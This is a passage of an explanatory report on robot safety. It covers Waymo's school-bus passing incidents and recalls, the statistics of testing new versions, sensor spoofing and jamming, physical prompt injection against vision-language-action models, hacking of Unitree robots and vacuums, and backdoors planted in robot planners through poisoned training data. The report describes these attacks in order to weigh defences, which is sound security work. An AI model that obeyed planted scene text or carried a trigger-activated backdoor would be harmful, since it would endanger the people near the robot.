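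The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. In the first known incident, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus whose stop arm was still out. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month, and on 30 October the company decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule. It installed the fix in stages from 5 to 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known incident. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

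The school district in Austin counted 19 incidents that autumn. According to The Robot Report, one car passed a bus while a student was still in the road, and five incidents came after Waymo had assured the district that updates would solve the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* places those five in November, when some cars may not yet have had the new software, which weakens the evidence that the fix failed.

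The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked the company on NHTSA's behalf whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo declined to suspend service and said it believed its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the November software, so the recall only recorded an existing fix.

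The incidents continued. Education Week (2026) reports that Austin's count had reached 23 when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends safety measures.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary report on one of these later incidents. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, in clear weather, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on the other side of an undivided road. The bus had its red lights on and two stop arms out.

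The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Four human drivers had already passed the bus, another followed the Waymo car past it, and nobody crashed.

The car had stopped correctly and sent the worker the right question, so the immediate error was the worker's. But the system let a single wrong answer override the signals that had made the car stop. For questions like this, a cautious design could require a second person to confirm any answer that lets the car move. That would take longer, but the law already requires the car to wait behind the school bus. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published this account in March.

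### The November 2026 query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query", an investigation into whether a recall worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 2,895 vehicles and that NHTSA will also look for the causes of the incidents that happened after the fix. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

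Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total number of incidents NHTSA counted is confidential. It may be considerably higher than the early Austin figures suggest. Fourteen of Austin's first 19 incidents came before Waymo's assurance to the district, so they probably came before the fix was complete. If NHTSA counted those 14, it must also have counted at least 15 later incidents for the later ones to be a majority.

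*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That would be an improvement on autumn 2025, when it received 12 in under two months. But a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation, as happened in the first known incident, and few school buses run during the summer holidays. Comparing the number of incidents per thousand encounters with stopped school buses before and after each update would provide much better evidence.

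### Was it a regression or a failed fix?

By Waymo's account, the original fault was a regression that appeared when an old rule about priority vehicles ran together with a new prediction method. This account is specific and plausible, but it rests on the company's own analysis. Waymo also wrote that its engineers had been studying "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which suggests that some cars were already doing so before the August release. If so, undoing the effect of that release would still have left some violations.

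The later incidents seem more likely to have come from an incomplete fix than from a second regression. They continued after the update, and no public evidence links them to a newer release. The 12 January incident also happened differently from what Waymo had described in its recall. The November software may therefore have fixed the fault it was written for but left other faults that let a car pass a bus. NHTSA has not yet established whether this explains most of the later cases, and its query does not mean it has found that the fix failed.

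Reverting to the software from before August would probably have stopped the original fault, but it would not have prevented a remote worker from giving a wrong answer. Closed-lane incidents recurred after Waymo's June 2026 update, which shows that installing a fix doesn't prove that it works.

### How many trials does a new version need?

Suppose a developer wants to show that a new version fails in fewer than 1 run in 1,000. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the probability of $n$ independent runs without a failure would be $0.999^n$. For 95% confidence, this has to be no more than 5%:

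$$0.999^{\,n}\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}995 .$$

The developer therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a single failure. If one run fails, the total needed rises to about 4,740. At two minutes per run, 3,000 runs take 100 hours. Strictly speaking, the count starts again with the next version.

Small tests support only weak claims about how often a robot fails. After 10 runs without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 26%. After 50, the limit falls to 5.8%. These limits hold only if the runs are independent and resemble real use, so 3,000 runs in one kitchen are weak evidence of how often the robot will fail in other kitchens.

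Detecting a modest regression takes a large test too. Suppose the old version succeeds 95% of the time and the new one 92%, which means that failures have risen by 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each version needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.95\times0.05+0.92\times0.08)}{(0.95-0.92)^2}\approx 1{,}055$$

runs. The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. Even with more than 2,100 runs in total, the developer would miss the regression one time in five.

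*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) gives 10 or 50 trials as typical for testing a robot policy. With 50 trials per version, the measured difference in success rate has a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points, so an update that lowers the success rate by 3 points can easily match or beat the old version by chance.

In simulation, developers can reduce the number of trials needed by giving both versions the same starting scenes. Suppose only the old version succeeds in 4% of scenes and only the new version succeeds in 1%, for the same net loss of 3 points. Running each version once on about 430 scenes is then enough for 80% power, because scenes where both versions succeed or both fail no longer add noise. The reduction is smaller if the policies' own randomness makes results vary between runs of the same scene.

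### Tests before release

A fixed regression test is a set of situations that every new version must handle before release. For a robotaxi, it could include a stopped school bus with traffic waiting behind it. Such tests are good at catching known faults that return, and developers can add a new test after each incident, but they can't cover situations nobody has thought of. If developers keep adjusting the policy until it passes, it may also improve on the test without becoming safer in other situations.

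Passing a test once is weak evidence of safety when a policy's movements are partly random. A version that fails in 10% of runs has a 90% chance of passing a test once and a 59% chance of passing it five times in a row. Developers therefore need to repeat the tests for the most dangerous situations many times.

When testing on real robots is slow, developers can save time with a sequential comparison, checking results as they come in and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary statistical test does not allow this, because each extra check is another chance to mistake random variation for a real difference. If two versions are equally good, checking five times at the usual 5% level raises the risk of declaring a difference to about 14%. Sequential methods use stricter stopping rules to keep the total risk within the chosen limit. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than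 Mine?* describes a sequential method that needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier methods.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to measures more detailed than success or failure. This could help with safety by letting a developer compare, for example, how hard two versions press on objects. But a sequential test can stop early only if the difference is large enough to show up quickly, so comparing versions on a rare failure still takes thousands of runs.

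### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the new version runs on working robots while the old version controls them. The new version gets the same camera images and computes what it would do. Developers then examine the moments when the two disagree. A silent trial of Waymo's August release might have shown the new version preparing to drive off while the old one stayed stopped behind a bus.

A silent trial exposes the new version to real conditions without letting it hurt anyone. However, the new version's actions are never carried out, so the trial can't test how it responds to their results. If it would have nudged a glass towards the edge of the table, the next picture still shows the glass in its original place, because the old version is controlling the robot. Silent trials can therefore catch a wrong first move but not the compounding errors that may follow.

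Developers also can't tell from a disagreement alone which version is right. Two good policies may go around a bottle on different sides, so developers need a way to find the few disagreements that matter among many harmless ones.

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a company installs the new version on a few robots and adds more if no problems appear. This limits the number of people exposed to a regression, but a rare fault may not show up in a small group. Suppose each car meets two stopped school buses a week and the new software makes it pass one bus in 1,000. A first group of 100 cars would have a 33% chance of at least one such incident in two weeks. A fleet of 3,000 would have about six incidents a week. Waymo's August release took several weeks to reach most of its cars, and the first incident it knows of came after that.

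Releasing updates in stages also delays useful fixes. Waymo took 12 days to install its school-bus correction, and the last citation it linked to the original fault came on 14 November, three days before it finished. A company can shorten the stages for an urgent fix, but then it has less time to notice if the fix causes a new problem.

Rollback means returning to the previous version. In October 2021, Tesla withdrew version 10.3 of the test software for its driver-assistance system within about a day of release and temporarily returned cars to version 10.2, after drivers reported false collision warnings and unexpected braking. Tesla could reverse the update quickly because drivers noticed the fault almost at once. If a robot occasionally passes a stopped school bus, or grips a saucepan slightly too loosely, the fault may go unnoticed for weeks.

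A rollback also brings back any faults the new version had fixed. It may fail if the old software can't use newer maps or a replaced sensor, so developers need to test the rollback as well as the update. If the regression came from a hosted model, the robot maker can go back only if the host still offers the old version.

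## How can false sensor signals mislead a robot?

A robot acts on what its sensors report, so an attacker who can change those reports can influence its behaviour without touching its software. In spoofing, the attacker feeds a sensor a false signal that the robot takes for a real measurement. For example, a false satellite signal can make a delivery robot calculate that it is in the next street. In jamming, the attacker drowns out the real signal, so the robot gets no satellite position. An attacker can also leave the sensors alone and place a physical object or text in the scene that the robot's model will misread.

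Jamming is usually easier to detect than spoofing, because a missing signal is obvious while a false one can look normal. A robot can also be misled by text it reads correctly, such as a planted sign, and a better camera won't stop it from obeying. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a failure of authority, in which the robot gives something it saw priority over instructions from the person it works for.

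### How each sensor can go wrong

| Sensor | What it measures | How a false input can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Light from the scene | Strong light hides the scene, projected light adds false shapes, and interference with the electronics or stabiliser corrupts or blurs the picture |
| Lidar | The return time of its own laser pulses | False pulses add objects or hide real ones |
| Satellite receiver | The timing of signals from satellites | A forged signal shifts the robot's position or clock |
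| Microphone | Sound | Signals that people can't hear register as noise or speech |
| Motion sensors | Acceleration and rotation | Sound or electrical interference registers as movement that did not happen |

In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on attacks and defences for cars, ground robots and drones, and found several reasons why an attack that works in the laboratory may fail on a moving vehicle. A false object usually has to persist over many frames, because tracking software tolerates brief errors. It also has to appear close to the vehicle to cause hard braking, and lidar spoofing is most difficult at close range, where a real object would return many points.

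### Phantom Menace

The most direct test on VLAs is *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested four models against six kinds of false camera input and two kinds of false microphone input, first in the LIBERO simulator and then on a real arm that moved blocks. The arm had two cameras and a microphone, and each model had ten trials per condition. The table shows some results for two of the models. The simulated figures are averages over four groups of tasks, with the strongest version of each camera disturbance.

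| False input | OpenVLA-OFT, simulated | OpenVLA-OFT, real arm | π0, simulated | π0, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 8/10 | 94% | 10/10 |
| Blinding light | 48% | 0/10 | 53% | 0/10 |
| Projected image | 93% | 1/10 | 91% | 1/10 |
| Blurred picture | 45% | 0/10 | 61% | 1/10 |
| Spoken instruction blocked | 62% | 7/10 | 18% | 0/10 |
| False instruction to stay still | 2% | 0/10 | 78% | 9/10 |

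Lu and colleagues describe the simulated and real results as strongly aligned. Both show that false inputs can stop these models from working, but some inputs had a much larger effect on the real arm than in simulation. A projected image hardly affected either model in simulation, but nearly always made both fail on the real arm. The real tests used one task and few trials, so the scores are rough. The researchers also controlled the arm and its surroundings, which a real attacker might not.

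A failed task isn't always dangerous. OpenVLA-OFT failed its task when a false voice command made it stay still, which is one of the safer things an arm can do. But Lu and colleagues also saw the arm drop objects, hit its surroundings, pick up the wrong thing and move erratically.

π0's resistance to the false instruction is not necessarily a sign of good security. VLAs seldom see examples of waiting in training, so π0 may simply not have learned to stay still when told to. The test therefore reveals little about how it would respond to other false instructions.

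### Patterns and text that models misread

An adversarial object is a real object whose shape or surface is designed to make a model misread the scene. Wang (2025) reports in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* that such attacks on VLAs cut success by up to 100% in simulated tasks. Printed patterns can also mislead real robots. In 2,000 real trials reported in *VLAGuard* (2026), robots facing severe versions of these patterns succeeded 23.0% of the time before the model was retrained.

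Text planted in a scene can mislead general vision-language models, which some robots use as planners. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes real-world tests in which models chose between movements such as stopping and turning. The text misled each model in more than 80% of cases overall, and in 55% to 97% of cases at night.

*RedPhys* (2026) describes attacks on 13 models meant for physical-world tasks. Neither larger models, nor extra training in physical reasoning, nor cleaning up the input gave general protection against these attacks.

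### Interference outside the laboratory

Among sensors, satellite positioning has the best-documented cases of real interference. Industry data cited by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ show more than 430,000 jamming and spoofing incidents in 2024. Interference also happens outside war zones. On 29 January 2026, the reported positions of at least seven ships near Los Angeles jumped, according to Inside GNSS's *LA/Long Beach VTIS Records Spoofing Event in January 2026 GPS Test Window* (2026).

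Harm is harder to attribute to spoofing. Splash247's *Governments Start Asking Shipping The Uncomfortable Questions On GNSS Spoofing* (2026), as republished by a navigation advocacy group, includes a photograph of the tanker Adalynn on fire after a collision with another tanker. The caption attributes the collision to GPS spoofing, but that is not an official finding.

On 14 May 2026, a medical plane hit a mountain in New Mexico, killing four people. ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026) reports that a notice had warned pilots to expect the disruption. A controller had the jamming stopped, then allowed it to resume once the pilots said they could see the airport. Investigators do not expect to give a cause until 2027. Radionavigation Lab's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) calls the jamming "a factor", a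 stronger claim than ABC News' account of the preliminary findings makes.

Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas Radionavigation Lab thinks the jamming was probably a safety measure. Some military tests in the area use false GPS signals, and the Army surrounds them with jammers so that civilian aircraft lose GPS instead of following a false position. The precaution makes sense only if a missing position is less dangerous than a wrong one, though losing GPS can still endanger an aircraft.

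These cases show that interference happens and can affect many vehicles at once. But people were in charge of the ships and the plane, so the evidence that false signals can mislead learned controllers comes from researchers' experiments instead.

### Why combining sensors may not help

A robot with several sensors may be able to use the correct ones to overrule a false one, depending on how much weight it gives each sensor. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models that combine a camera with radar, using recorded driving data and altering one sensor's data at a time. False camera data severely damaged the models' ability to detect objects and judge distance, even though the radar data were correct. False radar data did much less harm.

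The models rely mainly on the camera because its images contain far more detail than the radar's few points. They also filter the radar data more heavily. Favoring the camera is sensible in ordinary training, because the camera is usually right. But if the training data contain no false camera signals, training gives the models no examples from which to learn when to discount the camera.

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, point out that learned weights set the balance between camera and lidar at each location, and that nobody can audit those weights. They also found that the sensors often disagree when nothing is wrong. Among about 400,000 labelled objects from three driving datasets, 16.8% of traffic cones were detected only by the camera. A rule that ignored anything the lidar missed would therefore ignore many real cones.

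Zhang and colleagues found that, of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, researchers had tested only 4 against a system that combines sensors. Many of the other 55 might fail against such a system.

### Comparing a measurement with a prediction

A consistency check predicts what a sensor should report and measures how far the actual reading is from that prediction. The difference means little by itself, since 5 metres is a large error for one receiver and normal for another. The check therefore scales it by the expected error. For a single position along a road, a common test is

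$$\chi^2=\frac{(z-\hat z)^2}{\sigma_{\text{pred}}^2+\sigma_{\text{meas}}^2},$$

where $z$ is the measured position, $\hat z$ is the predicted one, and the two $\sigma$ terms are the typical errors of the prediction and the measurement. The usual threshold is 3.841. If the errors follow a normal distribution, honest readings exceed it 5% of the time.

Suppose satellite positioning reports that the delivery robot has jumped 5 metres since the last reading, while its wheel sensors report 0.2 metres. If the old position was right, the robot should be 0.2 metres further on, so the difference is 4.8 metres. With a typical error of 0.1 metres for the prediction and 0.5 metres for the satellite reading,

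$$\chi^2=\frac{4.8^2}{0.1^2+0.5^2}=\frac{23.04}{0.26}\approx 89 .$$

This is far above 3.841, so the robot ignores the satellite reading and continues to use its wheels.

The result changes if the expected errors are larger. A Kalman filter is the standard method for combining readings from position sensors. When a reading passes the check, the filter moves the position estimate towards it by a fraction $\sigma_{\text{pred}}^2/(\sigma_{\text{pred}}^2+\sigma_{\text{meas}}^2)$ of the difference between them. The table shows the results for the same 4.8-metre difference.

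| Error expected in the prediction | Error expected in the satellite reading | $\chi^2$ | Decision | Change in estimated position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.5 m | 89 | Reject | None |
| 0.1 m | 3 m | 2.6 | Accept | 0.5 cm |
| 2.5 m | 0.5 m | 3.5 | Accept | 4.6 m |

In the last row, the robot's estimate of its own position is uncertain and it gives heavy weight to the satellite reading, so it accepts almost the whole false jump. Its next prediction starts from the wrong place. If a lidar then reports the true position, the check may reject that reading.

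Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, found this effect in the positioning software of Baidu's Apollo, a driving system already used in robotaxis. The software combined GPS, lidar and motion sensors and used the same kind of check. The researchers replayed recorded sensor data with false GPS positions added. In 71% of cases, even the most effective false signal moved the estimate by less than 50 centimetres, too little to take the car off the road, which would require more than 90. But in a few cases the error grew exponentially, until the software relied on the GPS and rejected data from its other sensors. This happened only when the software's position estimate was relatively uncertain. When the researchers designed their attempts to exploit these moments and used the best settings for each recording, at least 97% moved the estimate far enough to take the car off the road.

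### What a consistency check misses

The check detects a disagreement but doesn't identify which sensor is wrong. If the robot is on the back of a moving truck, its wheel sensors register no movement, but the satellite reading correctly shows that it is moving. A genuine satellite reading can also differ sharply from the robot's own estimate after a gap in reception, because the estimate drifted during the gap.

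A false position that drifts slowly may pass every individual check. Comparing the total movement over a longer period can reveal the drift, but ordinary measurement errors also add up. For example, a 1% error in wheel size produces a 5-metre discrepancy after 500 metres.

At ten readings a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means the robot rejects a genuine reading every two seconds on average. This does little harm if the robot just skips that reading, but it could hardly work if it stopped each time. It could instead wait for five rejections in a row before stopping. If errors were independent, the chance of rejecting five genuine readings in a row would be about 1 in 3.2 million. But reflections from a building can distort readings for several seconds, so false stops would be more common than that. The robot would also take about half a second to react to a real attack.

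### Other defences and their gaps

A plausibility limit rejects readings that are physically impossible. For example, a delivery robot with a top speed of walking pace can reject a position reading that jumps 5 metres in a tenth of a second, because that would require moving at 180 km/h. This check doesn't require estimating any errors, but it can't detect a false position that moves at walking pace.

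Using different kinds of sensor helps because one false signal is less likely to mislead them all. A forged satellite signal would probably mislead two receivers side by side, but it wouldn't affect wheel sensors. Suppose two sensors each give a wrong reading 1% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong at once 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each sensor's errors had a shared cause, both would be wrong at once about 0.11% of the time.

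Shared causes of failure can be hard to spot. Radionavigation Lab's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026) explains that GPS also sets ships' clocks and helps to control their radar, so interference can affect equipment that seems independent. Robots that use satellite time to match up their camera and lidar data could have the same weakness. A monitor that uses the same model or the same false position as the system it checks may also fail to detect that system's mistakes.

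Training can prepare a model for a sensor that fails completely. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a driving model trained with some sensors randomly switched off. The model kept 85% of its usual detection score without cameras and 67% without lidar. This training helps with jamming if the robot recognises that the sensor has failed, but it helps less with spoofing, because a spoofed sensor still appears to work.

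Signal authentication addresses spoofing more directly. The transmitter adds a cryptographic code that a forger can't produce, and the receiver rejects signals without it. Civilian GPS had no such protection when Shen and colleagues wrote in 2020. New protections take time to reach old equipment, and Humphreys said in 2026 that many ships still use only the original civilian GPS signal. Authentication doesn't prevent jamming, and it can't verify the ordinary light that reaches a camera. Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses to distinguish them from an attacker's, although Zhang and colleagues note that stronger attacks have partly overcome this.

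Robust training shows a model false inputs and teaches it to take the correct action despite them. When Lu and colleagues did this with simulated camera attacks, OpenVLA's average success rate with moderately blurred pictures rose from almost zero to 44%. Its success rate with projected images rose only from 42% to 45%. None of the four models tested lost more than about 3 percentage points of success in normal conditions. The tests were run only in simulation. They also used the same six kinds of camera attack as the training, so they don't show how well the models would handle a new kind.

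*VLAGuard* reports that training that protected the model's attention from misleading patterns raised success on real robots from 23.0% to 67.4%, though almost a third of trials still failed. Protection against false images may not extend to other inputs. In *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, Guo, Wu and colleagues found that models made robust to visual disturbances did not become more robust to other kinds.

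To guard against planted text, Liu and colleagues recommend that the robot track the source of each piece of information and what that information is allowed to change. The robot could then read on a sign that a door is locked, but it would not take a new task from the sign. But a robot must obey some signs, such as stop signs, and a forged sign may look identical to a real one.

When its sensors disagree, a robot can slow down to travel less far while it gathers more evidence. But slowing down doesn't correct a wrong position estimate, and it can be dangerous in fast traffic. Attackers can also exploit a robot's safety responses. Liu and colleagues describe attacks that trigger these responses repeatedly until the robot is useless. An attacker could easily immobilise a robot that stops at every disagreement, perhaps in front of an ambulance.

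## What can happen when a robot, its model or its network is hacked?

A hacker gets into the robot's computer, the company's servers, the model or the channel that carries people's requests, whereas an attacker who spoofs a sensor needs no access to the robot's computer. The robot's dangerous behaviour can look the same in each case, so Liu and colleagues classify attacks by the first part of the system that becomes untrustworthy. If an arm swings at somebody because an intruder sent a false command, a new password may prevent a repeat, but it won't help if someone planted that behaviour in the training data.

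Most of the public evidence comes from researchers who broke into test robots. It shows what an intruder could do, but not how often intruders try.

### The Unitree disclosures

Many robots have a short-range Bluetooth link so that the owner can connect them to Wi-Fi. On 20 September 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in this feature that let anyone in range take complete control of four models made by the Chinese company Unitree: the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes it as the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of.

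An intruder with complete control of the main computer can gain access to the robot's cameras, microphones and motors. Andreas Makris, who found the flaw with Kevin Finisterre, warned that an intruder could also copy data and block new software without the owner noticing. Their published demonstration only made the robot restart.

The researchers said that an infected robot could take over others within range without further human help. However, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA marked the attack as not automatable, though it rated the flaw's technical impact as total. Bluetooth's short range would limit any spread, so a warehouse full of these robots would be at much more risk than robots in separate homes.

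Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025. The company stopped replying in July, and the pair went public two months later. On 29 September, Unitree said that it had completed "the majority of the fixes" and would release them soon.

Researchers have since found more weaknesses. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a US government record, describes weak protection of software updates. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports two flaws that Olivier Laflamme found in the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists as a separate model from the G1. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists a flaw in the Go2, rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity.

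| Made public | Robots | What an intruder could do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Go2, B2, G1, H1 | Take full control from nearby | Unitree said most fixes were complete |
| February 2026 | Apparently all current Unitree models | Alter an update that the robot would then trust | No publicly known way to install one without the owner's knowledge |
| August 2026 | G1 EDU | Take full control, in one case from nearby | Cloud fix in July; new robot software on 1 September |
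| October 2026 | Go2 | Run commands on the robot's computer | Not known to be exploited on 24 October |

Unitree handled the August case much better than the 2025 one. It fixed the flaw in its cloud service before Laflamme published, and paid $6,700 in rewards for the work, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). The software released on 1 September reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not checked this. Laflamme also said the attack could spread between robots, but tested this with only two robots in one room.

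Still, new flaws keep appearing. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes an earlier weakness in Unitree's Go1 that allowed remote surveillance without a login, and concludes that security improvements have not carried over consistently from one generation to the next.

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot-security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers focus on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. The long list therefore does not prove that Unitree's robots are less secure than others.

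Reporting a vulnerability promptly helps only if the manufacturer responds. When Unitree stopped replying in 2025, the researchers could either publish, which would also inform attackers, or leave owners unaware of the risk. Makris was particularly concerned that police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing a Go2, and said the force had ignored attempts to warn it.

### Signed updates

An intruder who can alter an update can change anything the update installs, including the policy. The standard protection is a digital signature. The maker computes a short fingerprint $h(m)$ of the update $m$ and uses a secret key to produce a signature $s$ from it. The robot holds a matching public key and installs the update only if

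$$\text{Verify}\big(k_{\text{public}},\,h(m),\,s\big)=\text{true}.$$

Changing the update changes its fingerprint, so the old signature no longer matches. Someone who copies the public key out of a robot still can't sign a new update, because that key only checks signatures.

Encryption alone hides an update's contents but does not stop someone who has the key from encrypting an altered version. According to the National Vulnerability Database, attackers could obtain the key material that protected Unitree's updates.

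A valid signature shows who issued an update, not whether the update is good. Waymo's faulty August 2025 release would have passed a signature check. Old versions keep their valid signatures, so an intruder might reinstall one with a known security flaw. A robot can refuse all older versions, but then its maker can't roll back a bad update. One solution is for the robot to accept an older version only with a new signed instruction from the maker.

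Makers also need a way to replace the signature method, because a robot may stay in use for many years. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that recent discoveries by AI companies threaten encryption systems, as Modern Robotics & A.I. reports. It is not public whether the discoveries affect the signatures on robot updates.

### Surveillance and false commands

A robot can send out private data without being hacked. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that a Unitree G1 sent sensor and status data to remote servers every five minutes without telling its operator. They argue that this violates European data-protection law. They have a commercial interest in robot security, but this finding describes the robot's actual behavior rather than a hypothetical attack. They also called the G1's security design the most mature they had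 seen in a commercial robot, so other robots may have similar or worse problems.

The same team ran an AI agent on the robot and had it begin preparing an attack on other computers. A hacked robot can therefore endanger the network it is connected to, even if it never moves.

Spain's cybersecurity agency has warned of flaws in version 5.5.0 of the controller app for the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use. According to a summary of the warning in Modern Robotics & A.I., anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it or trigger its emergency stop without logging in. Another flaw let an intruder on the local network cut off the real operator. The agency reported no fix.

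An operator may not notice false commands if the intruder also controls the data the robot sends back. Researchers at Georgia Tech tampered with the control data of a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot 3. The robot followed a completely different path, but its controller detected no error because the false data matched the expected pattern. A consistency check like the one for satellite positions would not help if all its inputs came through the compromised link, but a separate camera watching the room might show that the robot was off course.

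Authenticating each command with a cryptographic code makes this kind of tampering much harder. Each command also needs a counter, or an intruder could record a genuine "move forward" command and resend it when somebody is standing in the way. The robot's replies need a code and a counter too.

Putting a robot on a separate network limits who can reach it. Mayoral-Vilches advised Unitree owners to connect their robots only to an isolated Wi-Fi network and to switch off Bluetooth. Isolation makes it harder for an attacker to get from a hacked laptop to the robot, or from a hacked robot to the laptop. However, a robot whose model runs on a distant server still needs an internet connection, and separating the home network doesn't protect against a weakness in that server.

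### One server, many robots

In 2026 a researcher known as tokay0 found that someone with a credential taken from one Shark robot vacuum could send commands to other Shark vacuums in the same cloud region. The researcher bought two vacuums for the test and controlled one with the other's credential. On models with the necessary hardware, this also gave access to the live camera, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

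Over 24 hours, the researcher saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region. About 674,000 of them gave replies associated with the command feature. These vacuums were visible on the network, but nobody is known to have hacked them. The company fixed the fault on its servers in July, so owners did not have to install anything.

*DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* (Tatar, 2026) describes a similar weakness that exposed camera feeds, microphone audio and home maps from thousands of vacuums. DJI has issued automatic patches.

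The Shark vacuum's credential was genuine, so authentication alone would not have blocked the commands. The service also needed to check whether that credential gave permission to control the robot receiving them. Similarly, in the G1 EDU case, Unitree's cloud service gave out a robot's key without checking that the person asking owned the robot.

A central server also makes it possible for many robots to be hacked at once. Suppose a company has 10,000 robots, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a separate break-in. On average, intruders will get into one robot a year. If there is instead a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that someone breaks into the server and gains control of every robot, the average is still one. Each owner faces the same risk, but a single break-in could now give an intruder 10,000 robots, more than the company's staff or the emergency services could deal with.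 Requiring separate permission for each robot and limiting how many robots one account can command at once make a mass takeover less likely.

### Behaviour planted in training data

Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues planted backdoors in language models that plan household tasks (*MuTRAP*, 2025; presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2026). A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. Developers often adapt a general model to a robot by training a small set of extra parameters. The researchers added harmful examples to the training data for these parameters and left the main model unchanged.

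The researchers tested seven openly available language models. When a request contained a trigger word, the plans included 97.3% to 100% of the harmful steps the researchers had chosen. Without a trigger, the plans almost never included such steps. Across five of the models, the altered planners' average success at ordinary simulated tasks was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than the clean planners', so a test of normal performance would not have exposed them.

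The researchers also gave a real robot arm a request that contained a trigger, and the resulting plan led it to pick up a toy knife and use it on a toy hand. The attack's near-100% success rate comes from the written plans of seven language models, and the paper gives no success rate for the physical robot. Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, however, reports it as the rate across "various robot models". The largest of the seven language models had 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the best current ones.

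An attacker would have to supply the training data or control the training, and later get the trigger into a request. Authenticating requests would make the second step harder, but a robot that obeys any voice in the room would not have that protection.

*MuTRAP* discusses several defences from other work but does not test any. They include a separate trusted model that writes safety rules for the scene and a logical check of every plan against those rules. This seems promising for planners, because the plan is a readable list in which a step like "cut hand" is easy to spot. The paper also discusses checking whether a plan matches the robot's own description of what it intends to do, and using a video model to watch for harmful actions, which it notes can detect them but may not prevent them. Koetsier reports that the team is working on security measures.

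A backdoor in a VLA may be harder to inspect because the model has no readable plan. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) trained SmolVLA, a small VLA, on a pick-and-place task with a real arm. Adding three poisoned demonstrations to 320 clean ones made the arm lock in one position and fail every time the trigger was present. Without the trigger, it still succeeded in about half its runs. Freezing is usually less dangerous than stabbing, but the result shows that very little bad data can compromise a model trained on a small dataset.

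Developers often share robot recordings openly, so they need to check where each one came from. They can record who contributed it, store its fingerprint so that later changes show up, and review recordings from unknown people before training. Spot checks are weak protection. If a reviewer inspected a random 32 of those 323 demonstrations, the chance of missing all three poisoned ones would be

$$\frac{291}{323}\times\frac{290}{322}\times\frac{289}{321}\approx 0.73 .$$

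Developers can also search a finished model for hidden behaviour. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) proposes a way to find and neutralise backdoors in policies trained by trial and error, without retraining them. This could help a company that buys a policy and can't see its training data. But a search that finds nothing does not prove that the model has no backdoor, because the search may not have tried the right trigger.

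### Harmful requests

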